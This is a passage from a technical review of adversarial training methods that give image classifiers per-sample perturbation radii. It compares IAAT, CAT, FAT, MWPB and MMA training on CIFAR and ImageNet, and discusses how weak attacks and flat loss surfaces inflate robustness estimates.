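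IAAT begins with a warm-up at a fixed radius of 8 levels, which lasts 5 epochs for a ResNet-18 and 10 for a Wide ResNet. Without the warm-up, the radii would shrink before the network had learned anything, because an untrained network is easy to fool at any radius.

The table follows one image after the warm-up. Its margin is 7.5 levels for the first four epochs and then grows to 10. We assume that PGD finds an adversarial example whenever one exists.

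| Epoch after warm-up | Margin | Attack at ε + 1.9 | Attack at ε | New radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 9.90, succeeds | 8.00, succeeds | 7.81 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 9.71, succeeds | 7.81, succeeds | 7.62 |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9.52, succeeds | 7.62, succeeds | 7.43 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 9.33, succeeds | 7.43, fails | 7.43 |
| 5 | 10 | 9.33, fails | not needed | 7.62 |
| 6 | 10 | 9.52, fails | not needed | 7.81 |
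| 7 | 10 | 9.71, fails | not needed | 8.00 |
| 8 | 10 | 9.90, fails | not needed | 8.19 |
| 9 | 10 | 10.09, succeeds | 8.19, fails | 8.19 |

The radius stops changing once the margin lies between ε and ε + 1.9. The perturbation then ends up to 1.9 levels short of the decision boundary, whereas DDN and MMA training take the image to the boundary or just across it. If an image has a margin of 2 levels after the warm-up, its radius needs 32 epochs to fall below 2 levels, and until then PGD can push the image well past the boundary.

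IAAT also needs more computation than fixed-radius training. With ten PGD steps per attack, choosing the radius takes 10 or 20 gradient computations and the training attack takes another 10, compared with 10 in total for a fixed radius.

On CIFAR-10, the average radius settled at about 11 levels, above the usual 8. Balaji and colleagues found that images with small radii often looked ambiguous to people, while those with large radii clearly belonged to one class. Images of different classes in standard datasets are usually more than twice the attack radius apart, which Bai and colleagues cite as evidence against the idea that a uniform radius of 8 is impossible for some images. But that evidence concerns images in the datasets, and the deer in Balaji and colleagues' example were not in the training set.

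### What IAAT gains and loses

The table compares IAAT with training at a fixed radius of 8 levels. Robust accuracy is measured under 100-step PGD at 8/255. The last column uses adversarial images made on a separately trained copy of the network.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean | Robust | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Fixed radius | 83.2% | 42.3% | 59.8% |
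| | IAAT | 87.3% | 41.2% | 59.9% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | Fixed radius | 86.9% | 44.8% | 62.8% |
| | IAAT | 91.3% | 46.5% | 58.2% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Fixed radius | 55.1% | 19.7% | 35.6% |
| | IAAT | 63.9% | 17.1% | 35.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | Fixed radius | 59.6% | 25.5% | 38.1% |
| | IAAT | 68.8% | 24.2% | 35.2% |

IAAT raised clean accuracy by about 4 points on CIFAR-10 and 9 on CIFAR-100, while robust accuracy changed by less than 3 points. The IAAT networks also had a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than any network Balaji and colleagues trained at a fixed radius from 1 to 8 levels.

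The Wide ResNet result on CIFAR-10 is less certain than the others. The paper reports its clean accuracy as 91.34% in the main results but 90.67% in two later tables, with the same robust accuracies throughout. The lower figure would reduce the gain in clean accuracy from 4.5 points to 3.8. This network was also 4.6 points less accurate than the fixed-radius one against transferred attacks, although it was more accurate against direct ones.

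On CIFAR-100, the warm-up lowered the Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 75.5% to 68.8% and raised its robust accuracy from 13.8% to 24.2%. Both accuracies moved in the same directions for the other three networks, but by less.

On ImageNet, the baseline was a fixed radius of 16 levels. The attacker there tried to make the network predict one randomly chosen class, which is harder than making it predict any wrong class, so these robust accuracies are not comparable with those elsewhere.

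| Network | Training | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Fixed radius | 51.0% | 50.9% | 49.1% | 44.7% | 35.8% |
| | IAAT | 62.7% | 61.5% | 54.6% | 39.9% | 22.7% |
| ResNet-101 | Fixed radius | 55.4% | 55.1% | 53.1% | 48.4% | 39.1% |
| | IAAT | 65.3% | 63.8% | 56.6% | 41.5% | 23.9% |
| ResNet-152 | Fixed radius | 57.3% | 56.8% | 54.8% | 49.9% | 40.4% |
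| | IAAT | 67.4% | 66.0% | 59.3% | 45.0% | 27.9% |

IAAT gained 10 to 12 points of clean accuracy but lost 13 to 15 points of robust accuracy at 16/255, the radius used to train the other networks. Its robust accuracy was higher than theirs at 8/255 and lower at 12/255. A network trained at a fixed radius of 8/255 might show a similar pattern, but Balaji and colleagues did not report one for ImageNet.

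### Customized adversarial training

Customized adversarial training (*CAT*; Cheng, Lei and colleagues, 2020) starts every image's radius at zero. In each epoch, it runs PGD at a radius 0.005 (1.3 levels) larger than the stored one. If the attack fails, the method stores the larger radius, up to a cap of 8 levels. If the attack succeeds, the stored radius stays the same. In both cases the network trains on the image that PGD returned, so adjusting the radius needs no extra attacks.

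For an image with a margin of 5 levels, the stored radius rises to 3.8 and stays there, because the next attack, at 5.1, succeeds. The network therefore trains on a perturbation just past the boundary. The stored radius never falls, so if the margin later shrinks to 2 levels, the image still gets perturbations of 5.1, whereas IAAT would slowly reduce them.

To show why one large radius is harmful, Cheng and colleagues trained VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 at fixed radii of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, then attacked all three at 0.01. Each network classified more than 99% of the attacked training images correctly, but robust accuracy on test images was 69.8% for the network trained at 0.01 and 66.0% for the one trained at 0.03. So a large radius can make a network generalise worse even when the network can classify training images correctly at that radius. This is a good argument for smaller radii,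 but not specifically for giving each image its own radius.

CAT also changes the training labels. A label normally gives the correct class a probability of 1, but at the boundary between two classes an ideal classifier would give each a probability of 0.5. CAT therefore replaces the label y with

ỹ = (1 − cε) · y + cε · u,

where ε is the image's radius on the 0-to-1 scale, c is 10, and u is a randomly drawn set of class probabilities. At the cap, cε is 0.31, so the correct class gets a target probability of about 0.72 on average. At a radius of 0.005, it gets about 0.96.

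This rule does not fit its motivation very well. An image with a tiny margin reaches the boundary at a small radius, so it keeps a nearly certain label where the classifier should be uncertain. An image with a very large margin gets the most uncertain label, although it is still far from the boundary at the maximum radius.

Cheng and colleagues reported that CAT gave a Wide ResNet much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier methods did. The second version of CAT below adds a term based on the Carlini-Wagner loss. Both attacks have a perturbation limit of 8/255.

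| Training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed radius | 87.3% | 52.7% | 50.7% |
| CAT, cross-entropy | 93.5% | 73.4% | 61.9% |
| CAT, mixed loss | 89.6% | 73.2% | 71.7% |

The robust accuracies are probably too high. The accuracy reported in the first version, from 2020, would nearly match that of the most robust ℓ∞ network in Bunzel's 2026 comparison. The 11.5-point gap between the two attacks is another reason for doubt. Cheng and colleagues noticed that networks trained with smoothed labels resist PGD better than Carlini-Wagner, so they introduced the mixed loss. This loss closes the gap but also trains the network against the second attack used to test it.

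In the paper's further checks, increasing PGD from 10 to 500 steps on a VGG-16 lowered robust accuracy by only about 2 points, and the networks also resisted adversarial images made on undefended networks. But more steps of the same attack may fail for the same reason as fewer, and images made on undefended networks are a weak test. The paper has no AutoAttack results.

Even if the figures are right, they provide little evidence about per-sample radii. When Cheng and colleagues tested the two parts of CAT separately on a VGG-16, neither the radii nor the label smoothing significantly improved robust accuracy over fixed-radius training, but combining them did.

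### Friendly adversarial training

Friendly adversarial training (FAT), from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020), runs PGD within a shared maximum radius but stops soon after the network's prediction changes. It does not store a radius for each sample. Zhang, Xu and colleagues wanted to avoid pushing images so far that they mix with images of another class.

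FAT looks for the lowest loss, not the highest, among the points within the radius that the network clearly misclassifies:

minimise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and L(x + δ, y) − min L(x + δ, k) ≥ ρ, where k runs over all classes.

The last condition requires the network to score a wrong class at least ρ higher than the correct one. If the network classifies every point within the radius correctly, FAT uses the point with the highest loss, as fixed-radius training does.

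In practice, a setting τ replaces ρ. PGD runs for up to ten steps of 0.007 (1.8 levels) and stops τ steps after the first misclassification. Suppose the maximum radius is 8 levels and the boundary lies 5 levels away in the direction PGD takes. The third step crosses the boundary and reaches 5.4 levels. With τ = 0, PGD stops there. With τ = 1 it continues to 7.1, and with τ = 2 it reaches the maximum of 8. An image that the network already misclassifies gets no perturbation when τ is 0.

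Because it stops early, FAT also computes fewer gradients per image than fixed-radius training, which computes ten. FAT's number rises during training as the network becomes harder to fool.

Zhang and colleagues tried every τ from 0 to 10 on two networks. Clean accuracy fell as τ rose, while robust accuracy improved at first and levelled off after about τ = 2, possibly because many images have already reached the maximum radius at that point, as in the example above.

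For the main CIFAR-10 network in the FAT experiments, τ started at 0 and rose by one at epochs 50 and 90 of 120. The final 30 epochs therefore used τ = 2, which for many images is close to fixed-radius training. Part of FAT's benefit may come from this gradual increase in difficulty.

They also added early stopping to TRADES and to MART, which puts extra emphasis on misclassified images. All attacks below have a limit of about 8/255, but their other settings differ between the three groups, so only comparisons within a group are reliable.

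| Training | Maximum radius in training | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 8/255 | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| FAT | 8/255 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 46.8% |
| FAT | 16/255 | 87.0% | 49.9% | 48.7% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.9% | 56.6% | 54.5% |
| FAT with TRADES | 8/255 | 86.6% | 56.0% | 54.3% |
| FAT with TRADES | 16/255 | 84.4% | 57.1% | 54.4% |
| MART | 8/255 | 83.6% | 58.2% | 53.7% |
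| FAT with MART | 8/255 | 86.4% | 57.9% | 52.3% |
| FAT with MART | 16/255 | 84.4% | 59.1% | 52.9% |

At a maximum radius of 8 levels, early stopping added 1.7 to 2.8 points of clean accuracy. Robust accuracy hardly changed, apart from a 1.4-point loss for MART under the Carlini-Wagner attack. Doubling the maximum radius removed most or all of the gain in clean accuracy and slightly increased robustness to PGD. Zhang and colleagues' best clean accuracy with plain FAT, 89.3%, is still about 6 points below that of a Wide ResNet with standard training, so their conclusion that robustness is possible "without compromising the natural generalization" goes too far.

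Early stopping also makes training possible at much larger radii. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, fixed-radius training essentially failed above 0.06 (15 levels), while FAT with τ at 0 or 1 kept its robustness to PGD up to 0.15 (38 levels). But neither method did well against the Carlini-Wagner attack above about 0.075. The PGD results fit Ding and colleagues' explanation that a large radius fails when it exceeds most margins early in training, because FAT stops the perturbation near the boundary however large the maximum is.

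### Larger budgets for robust samples

Fakorede, Atsague and Tian (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget*, agreed that more robust images should get larger perturbations, but objected to stopping at the boundary. Their main rule, the margin-weighted perturbation budget (MWPB), sets the radius to

ε_i = 8/255 · exp(α · (p_y − max p_k)), where k runs over the wrong classes.

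Here p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class for the unaltered image, and the p_k are those for the wrong classes. For standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, α was 0.58, which gives radii like these:

| Correct class | Most probable wrong class | Radius in levels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 13.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 8.5 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 8.0 |
| 0.20 | 0.70 | 6.0 |

The method stores nothing between epochs and needs no extra attack, only the network's output on the unaltered image. It does not limit the radius to the image's distance from the decision boundary. A correctly classified image with a margin of 1 level gets a radius of at least 8, so PGD can push it 7 levels or more into another class. Misclassified images, which IAAT leaves unaltered, get a radius of at least 4.5 levels.

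Fakorede and colleagues justified the rule with a linear approximation, under which an attack of radius ε raises the loss by ε times the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the image. They argued that images with a higher loss also have a larger gradient, so a shared radius has less effect on robust images, which need a larger radius to be useful in training. The loss and the gradient rise together in a two-class linear model, but in a deep network the gradient also depends on how steeply the logits change near each image, so an image with a lower loss can have a larger gradient.

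Their objection to keeping samples at the boundary rests mainly on experiments. On a Wide ResNet, they measured robust accuracy under AutoAttack of 44.5% for MMA training, 51.9% for fixed-radius training and 54.2% for MWPB, with clean accuracy between 86% and 87% for all three. They added that IAAT's own results show less robustness to PGD than fixed-radius training, which is true of its ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 but not of its Wide ResNet. The MMA result is strong evidence against MMA training as a whole, but not necessarily against keeping samples at the boundary. MMA training also gives a third of the loss's weight to unaltered images and stops enlarging margins beyond a threshold, and either could lower robustness.

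The training schedule also matters. Fakorede and colleagues trained for 80 epochs at a fixed radius of 4 levels, then used MWPB for the last 30. Their tests of α on the Wide ResNet help separate the two effects.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 86.2% | 51.9% |
| Warm-up, then MWPB with α = 0.1 | 88.9% | 51.7% |
| Warm-up, then MWPB with α = 0.3 | 88.3% | 52.6% |
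| Warm-up, then MWPB with α = 0.58 | 86.8% | 54.2% |
| Warm-up, then MWPB with α = 1.2 | 83.8% | 53.5% |
| MWPB without warm-up | 84.4% | 53.9% |

With α at 0.1, the radii lie between 7.2 and 8.8 levels, so the last 30 epochs are almost the same as fixed-radius training. Yet this network had 2.7 points more clean accuracy than the fixed-radius one and nearly the same robust accuracy. Most of that gain probably comes from the warm-up. Raising α to 0.58 lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points and raised robust accuracy by 2.5 points.

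The extra robustness may not come from giving images different radii either. A network is confident about most of its training images, so a larger α raises the average radius. Comparing MWPB against a uniform radius of 10 or 12 levels after the same warm-up would settle this, but Fakorede and colleagues did not report such a test.

The improvement in robustness does hold across datasets. With a ResNet-18, MWPB raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10, 3.8 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 1.8 on Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and rose by 2.4 points on Tiny ImageNet.

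A second rule, SDWPB, replaces the difference between two probabilities with a measure of how far all the classes' probabilities are from the correct one's. Its radii never fall below 8 levels. Oddly, an image that the network misclassifies with complete certainty gets a radius of 9.7 levels, while one on which it is completely undecided gets 8. SDWPB's results on the Wide ResNet were still almost the same as MWPB's, which suggests that the exact radii of misclassified images matter little.

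### Three grades of radius

*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses only four radii. Misclassified images get zero, and correctly classified ones get 5, 10 or 15 levels. The original design sorts images by the margin that DeepFool measures on a network trained at 8 levels. To save computation, the experiments use the network's largest logit instead, with cut-offs at 2 and 6.

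The lower cut-off controls the tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. Raising it from 2 to 4 moves more images into the 5-level grade. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 85.3% to 87.7% and lowered robust accuracy under PGD from 55.6% to 52.1%.

With the cut-off at 2, the network had 48.5% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A fixed-radius network had 47.7% robust accuracy and 83.5% clean accuracy. The radii explain only part of the improvement, because the method also changes the loss and uses the logits of a second network, trained at 6 levels, to guide the first. But robustness fell when Liang and colleagues kept these additions and gave all correctly classified images the same radius.

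### The same images under each rule

The next table shows the perturbation size, in levels, that each rule gives for three images under the CIFAR-10 settings above. It assumes that the margins stay constant long enough for the radii to settle and, as before, that PGD moves straight towards the boundary.

| Method | Misclassified image | Margin 5 | Margin 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius | 8 | 8 | 8 |
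| IAAT | 0 | 3.1 to 5 | 18.1 to 20 |
| CAT | at least 1.3 | 5.1 | 8 to 9.3 |
| FAT, τ = 0 | 0 | 5.4 | 8 |
| FAT, τ = 2 | 3.6 | 8 | 8 |
| MWPB | 4.5 to 8 | 8 to 14.3 | 8 to 14.3 |
| Moderate-margin | 0 | 5, 10 or 15 | 5, 10 or 15 |

CAT can slightly exceed its cap because the algorithm tries the larger radius before applying the cap. The last two methods give ranges because they never measure the margin during training, and confidence and logits indicate it only roughly.

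IAAT is the only method here that moves the image with margin 20 close to the boundary. This does not help in a test at 8/255, but it may explain why IAAT's average radius rose to 11 levels while many individual radii fell.

### Recent work on radii and schedules

Researchers still cite the early methods as the main examples of this approach. *Can Attack Difficulty Be Characterized Before Optimization?* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors, lists MMA training, CAT and FAT, along with a method that changes each sample's weight in the loss instead of its radius.

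Other recent methods keep a shared radius and adapt something else. *SORA* (2026) adapts the attack's step size to make fast adversarial training more reliable. As usual, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 still falls as the training radius grows, from 87.9% at 4 levels to 79.9% at 8 and 67.7% at 16.

*Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) uses the same radius for all samples but changes it over time when fine-tuning a network, pretrained without adversarial training, for a new task. On a dataset of aircraft photographs, every reported accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was below 8% with a fixed training radius and above 31% with a scheduled one. Because a schedule alone can make such a large difference, a fair test of per-sample radii has to give the fixed-radius network the same warm-up schedule.

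## When the chosen sizes are wrong or training on them fails

In fixed-radius training, a weak attack produces examples that are too easy, but it doesn't change the radius the developer set. In most per-sample methods, the attack also determines the radius, so its errors affect both the examples and their perturbation sizes. These errors can go unnoticed if the final test uses a similar attack.

### Errors in the measured distance

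Minimum-norm attacks work least well on robust networks, the kind adversarial training is meant to produce. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on an MNIST network trained with IBP, a defence based on guaranteed bounds.

| Attack | Success rate | Median ℓ2 length | Gradient computations per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.6% | not reported | 90,000 |
| FMN | 89.1% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
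| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| DDN | 99.3% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |

Most of these figures come from attacks run for 1,000 iterations, ten times as many as Rony and colleagues used in training. With 100 iterations, FMN's success rate fell to 67.8% and ALMA's median perturbation quadrupled. An attack that works well on an undefended network may therefore become unreliable as training makes the network more robust.

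When an attack fails, neither DDN nor MMA training perturbs the image in that step. If attacks succeeded as often as FMN does with 100 iterations, about a third of the images would be left unperturbed.

A successful attack can also overestimate the distance to the boundary. It may move in the right direction but go too far, which puts the image well past the boundary and gives it a higher loss than intended, as an oversized fixed radius would. Or it may find only a more distant part of the boundary, for example at 0.5 when the nearest part is at 0.3. The update then pushes the distant part away and may leave the margin at 0.3. MMA with a threshold of 0.4 would exclude this image from the adversarial part of the loss, although its margin is still below the threshold.

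More iterations help but make every training step slower. SuperDeepFool stops when it succeeds, so it uses extra computation only on images that need it. Another option is to retry failed attacks from a slightly different starting point. Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020, *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*) did this when measuring distances with DeepFool, adding random noise to the image until an attack succeeded.

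### Training that weakens its own attack

Training can also make the attack worse. Ding and colleagues saw this in OMMA, a version of MMA training that leaves out the extra loss on unaltered images and trains only on boundary points and misclassified images.

They attacked 50 training images and 50 test images with PGD at 8/255 and kept the attempts that failed. They then measured the logit margin loss at nine points between each original image and its perturbed version. The loss hardly changed across these points in the OMMA network, but rose more clearly in a fixed-radius network. PGD uses the slope of the loss to choose a direction, so a nearly flat loss gives it little information about where to move.

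Training might favour such a surface because, by the margin formula, lowering the loss at the boundary by a given amount moves the boundary further when the surface is flatter. OMMA also doesn't directly push the network to classify an unaltered image confidently once it classifies the image correctly.

Ding and colleagues found that adversarial images transferred from other networks caused errors that PGD had missed. The table gives accuracies on CIFAR-10 under attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255. The MMA and OMMA figures are averages of two training runs.

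| Training | Clean | PGD on the network itself | With transferred images added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed radius 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 46.5% |
| OMMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.2% | 46.4% | 42.8% |
| MMA, d_max 12/255 | 88.8% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| OMMA, d_max 20/255 | 87.3% | 52.3% | 45.5% |
| MMA, d_max 20/255 | 86.2% | 48.4% | 46.5% |
| OMMA, d_max 32/255 | 86.2% | 54.9% | 46.7% |
| MMA, d_max 32/255 | 84.6% | 49.2% | 46.6% |

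With the highest threshold, the OMMA networks seemed to be 8 points more robust than the fixed-radius network, but this lead disappeared when Ding and colleagues added the transferred images. PGD had missed adversarial examples within the radius.

Adding the clean loss reduced the gap between the two tests from about 8 points to less than 3. It did not make the networks with the highest threshold more robust at 8/255, but it raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 16.0% to 18.6%.

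The additional loss on clean images lowered clean accuracy at the two higher thresholds. Ding and colleagues explain that it makes the loss surface steeper, which strengthens the training attack and shifts training towards robustness. Of the three weightings of the two losses they tried, the one that gave the clean loss the least weight, one third, worked best.

Training with a shared radius can also produce flat surfaces. On MNIST, Ding and colleagues trained a network with a shared ℓ∞ radius that grew to 0.4. Its robust accuracy at that radius was 89.9% under PGD alone and 79.0% once transferred images were added, a larger gap than for either MMA network.

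### Small margins early in training

Mickisch and colleagues tracked how far 1,000 images were from the decision boundary while training small networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures. The images were very close to the boundary before the first weight update, and their average distance jumped in the first epoch. It then declined with standard training, even while the test error was still improving. It stayed much higher when PGD examples made up half of each batch.

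A method that measures margins on an untrained network will therefore find very small ones. Most images will have no margin, because a network that picks among ten classes at random misclassifies nine in ten. Whether this prevents the network from becoming robust depends on how the method uses the measurement.

The danger is greatest for IAAT, which relies on its warm-up to keep the stored radii from shrinking too early. A radius that fell to 2 levels would need more than 30 epochs to return to 8, even if every later attack failed.

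DDN and MMA training do not have this problem, because the loss at the boundary is substantial even for an image with a tiny margin. Ding and colleagues measured a median ℓ2 distance to the boundary of 0.08 on a standard CIFAR-10 network, yet DDN training starts from a network of this kind and ends with a median of about 0.8. The clean stage does not fix the small margins, which are still present when DDN training begins.

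Progress may still be slow at first. If a network is confident about an image only 0.08 from the boundary, its logits must change steeply over that distance. By the margin formula, each reduction in loss then moves the boundary only a little.

Fakorede and colleagues warm up at half the usual radius for the opposite reason. Their rules set the radius from the network's confidence, and an untrained network gives every class a similar probability, so the radii start near 8 levels. They worry that large radii produce small gradients early in training and can leave the network stuck near its starting point.

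| Rule | Warm-up | Clean | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MWPB | No | 84.4% | 53.9% |
| MWPB | Yes | 86.9% | 54.2% |
| SDWPB | No | 83.1% | 53.8% |
| SDWPB | Yes | 86.0% | 54.1% |

For these two rules, leaving out the warm-up lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 to 2.9 points but robust accuracy by only about 0.3 points.

### Images that keep small perturbations

Some images still have small margins at the end of training. Mickisch and colleagues found that misclassified images lay much closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified ones, and kept getting closer during both standard and adversarial training. They suggest that weight updates pull the boundary towards these images until it passes them. An image that has just become correctly classified has a margin close to zero, so training can keep producing new boundary samples. Those that appear late have little time to gain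 a larger margin.

DDN and MMA training give such images tiny perturbations, so the model may never train on them at the test radius. Fixed-radius training does use that radius but may not give better results. Ding and colleagues used the Carlini-Wagner attack to measure ℓ2 distances for 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training | Clean | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
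| MMA, d_max 1 | 88.4% | 0.32 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| MMA, d_max 2 | 84.2% | 0.26 | 0.92 | 1.62 |
| MMA, d_max 3 | 81.2% | 0.21 | 0.92 | 1.73 |
| Fixed radius 0.5 | 89.2% | 0.32 | 0.76 | 1.21 |
| Fixed radius 1.0 | 83.8% | 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.62 |
| Fixed radius 1.5 | 76.0% | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.87 |
| Fixed radius 2.5 | 65.2% | 0.00 | 0.88 | 2.10 |

On every network, at least a quarter of the images were within 0.32 of being misclassified, well short of the usual test radius of 0.5. Larger thresholds and larger fixed radii both raised the 75th percentile of the distance to misclassification and lowered the 25th, so the extra robustness went to images that were already fairly safe. At a fixed radius of 2.5, more than a quarter of the images were misclassified before any attack.

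This supports the view that robustness at a large radius cannot be achieved for some images. Ding and colleagues describe robustness at 32/255 as impossible for their network with that threshold, and argue that MMA training in effect ignores the requirement where it cannot be met. For Balaji and colleagues' bird image, the requirement would be wrong because the permitted region contains deer.

But a larger margin may be possible even when the current one is small. Cheng and colleagues' VGG-16 results suggest that the difficulty may be that robustness on training images does not carry over to test images. The best perturbation size for a boundary sample therefore depends on whether enlarging its margin also helps similar unseen images, and the margin alone is not enough to determine this.

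One alternative is to leave the radius unchanged and give boundary samples more weight in the loss. Fakorede and colleagues tested three such methods. All three had lower robust accuracy than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack, although two scored more than 4 points higher than it under PGD.

None of these experiments examined mislabelled images separately, but the training rules make the effects predictable. If a photograph of a cat is labelled "dog", fixed-radius training trains the network to classify every image within the radius as "dog". MMA training starts with the unaltered photograph, which limits the damage at first. But it gives misclassified images full weight, and once the network has learned the wrong label, MMA training begins to enlarge the region classified as "dog".

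### Caps and thresholds for easy images

An image far from the boundary could get a very large perturbation, so DDN training needs a cap and MMA training needs a threshold. Ding and colleagues usually set the threshold above the radius they would choose for fixed-radius training, and many images' distance from the boundary never reaches it.

A threshold above the test radius can still be too low. In the CIFAR-10 tests above, MMA training had about 3 points less robust accuracy at 8/255 with d_max at 12/255 than at 20/255. This is probably partly because the training attack overestimates margins, so an image's measured margin can reach the threshold while its true margin is smaller. Margins also tend to be smaller on test images than on training images.

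A further increase to 32/255 did not clearly improve robustness at the test radius, only against larger perturbations, and it lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points. A developer who knows the attacker's limit would therefore do better with the middle setting.

The pattern on MNIST was similar. Raising the ℓ2 threshold from 2 to 4 increased average robust accuracy at a radius of 3.0 from 7% to 39% and lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Raising it to 6 left robust accuracy at that radius unchanged and lowered clean accuracy by about another 0.4 points. Perturbations of this size can also change which digit a person sees, as Rony and colleagues found on their own MNIST network.

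In Fakorede and colleagues' method, the setting α caps the MWPB radius at 8 · exp(α) levels. Raising α from 0.58 to 1.2 lifts this cap from 14.3 to 26.6 levels. This lowered accuracy under AutoAttack but raised accuracy under PGD from 59.2% to 59.7%, and SDWPB showed the same pattern. A developer who tuned α with PGD alone would choose too large a radius and also lose clean accuracy. Fakorede and colleagues chose α values for MWPB from 0.15 to 0.7 across datasets and training losses, so a good setting for one task may be poor for another.

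### Robustness that shrinks under stronger attacks

The best-known case is Ding and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network with d_max at 32/255. At ℓ∞ 8/255, its robust accuracy was 50.20% under ten PGD attacks of 100 steps each. Adding transferred images lowered it to 47.18%, with a total of 320 attacks per test image. Croce and Hein then used AutoAttack and measured a robust accuracy below 42%. The network was the same in all three tests, so the later attacks found adversarial examples that the earlier ones had missed.

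PGD's known weaknesses explain part of the difference. Croce and Hein point to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can round to zero when the network is very confident. In their tests on 43 defended models, adjusting the step size automatically lowered average robust accuracy by about 1 point compared with the best fixed-step version, and replacing cross-entropy with the Carlini-Wagner loss lowered it by more than 4 points. But Ding and colleagues had already used the Carlini-Wagner loss in half of their PGD attacks, so the choice of loss probably doesn't explain most of the difference.

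Their PGD attacks were also untargeted, so any wrong class counted as a success. Such an attack may move toward the class that is closest at first and miss a nearer boundary elsewhere. AutoAttack includes attacks that target each of the nine wrong classes in turn. This difference matters more for MMA training because it trains with an untargeted PGD attack of only ten steps. Training can only remove the adversarial examples that this attack finds, and a test with a similar attack will miss many of the same examples that the training attack missed.

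The flat loss surface probably contributes too, because the clean loss only partly corrects it. In the earlier table, the gap between PGD alone and PGD with transferred images grows from 0.4 points at the lowest MMA threshold to nearly 3 at the highest.

The way Ding and colleagues chose the final network may have made the problem worse. During training, they used AN-PGD, the method's own attack, to measure the average margin on 5,000 held-out images, and kept the version of the network with the largest average margin. This favors robust networks, but also networks on which AN-PGD works badly.

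They checked for misleading gradients with SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. On 100 test images, SPSA never succeeded where PGD had failed. This is weak evidence, because a 5-point drop would be only five of those images, and SPSA can miss far more than that. Fakorede and colleagues trained a larger network with MMA and tested it with several attacks at 8/255.

| Attack | Fixed-radius network | MMA network |
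|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.1% | 57.1% |
| PGD with Carlini-Wagner loss | 55.0% | 57.6% |
| SPSA | 61.1% | 59.9% |
| AutoAttack | 51.9% | 44.5% |

The MMA network was slightly ahead under PGD but more than 7 points behind under AutoAttack. SPSA found fewer adversarial examples than PGD on both networks. Changing PGD's loss did not reveal the weakness either, so a vanishing cross-entropy gradient is an unlikely cause. This result fits the explanation based on untargeted attacks.

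Per-sample sizes do not always lead to such a drop. Fakorede and colleagues' MWPB network scored 5.0 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, close to the fixed-radius network's drop of 4.2 points. The ℓ2 version of MMA training also loses less accuracy under stronger attacks. With d_max at 1, Ding and colleagues measured 66.2% robust accuracy at a radius of 0.5, and Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues later measured 67.6% with AutoAttack on 1,000 images. When they replaced AutoAttack's most expensive component with SuperDeepFool, they measured 63.4%, so the true value may be a few points lower than in the original test.

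The large drop may therefore come from the combination of ℓ∞ training, a high threshold and a weak training attack. Running AutoAttack on Ding and colleagues' ℓ∞ networks with lower thresholds would help separate these causes.

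## Arguments over whether training at the decision boundary costs clean accuracy

Suppose a network correctly classifies a training photograph of a bird. A minimum-norm attack moves the image to the decision boundary, where the network gives "deer" the same probability as "bird". Training on the altered image with the label "bird" moves the boundary away from the original photograph. The network now classifies some inputs as birds that it used to classify as deer. If these include unaltered photographs of deer, clean accuracy falls.

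The same update can also raise clean accuracy, because some of the inputs that change class may be birds that the network had misclassified as deer. Moving the network's decision boundary away from the bird corrects mistakes until it reaches the true boundary, where an ideal classifier would change its answer, and creates new mistakes beyond that point. An attack measures only the distance to the network's boundary, so the measurement does not show whether the update is correcting mistakes or creating them.

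### Overlap, cross-over and excess margin

Balaji and colleagues object to the overlap in fixed-radius training, which occurs when radii reach past the true boundary. Ideally, they would give each image the largest radius that contains no image of another class, which is close to what boundary training tries to do. Their argument therefore applies to boundary training only if the network's boundary has already moved too far out.

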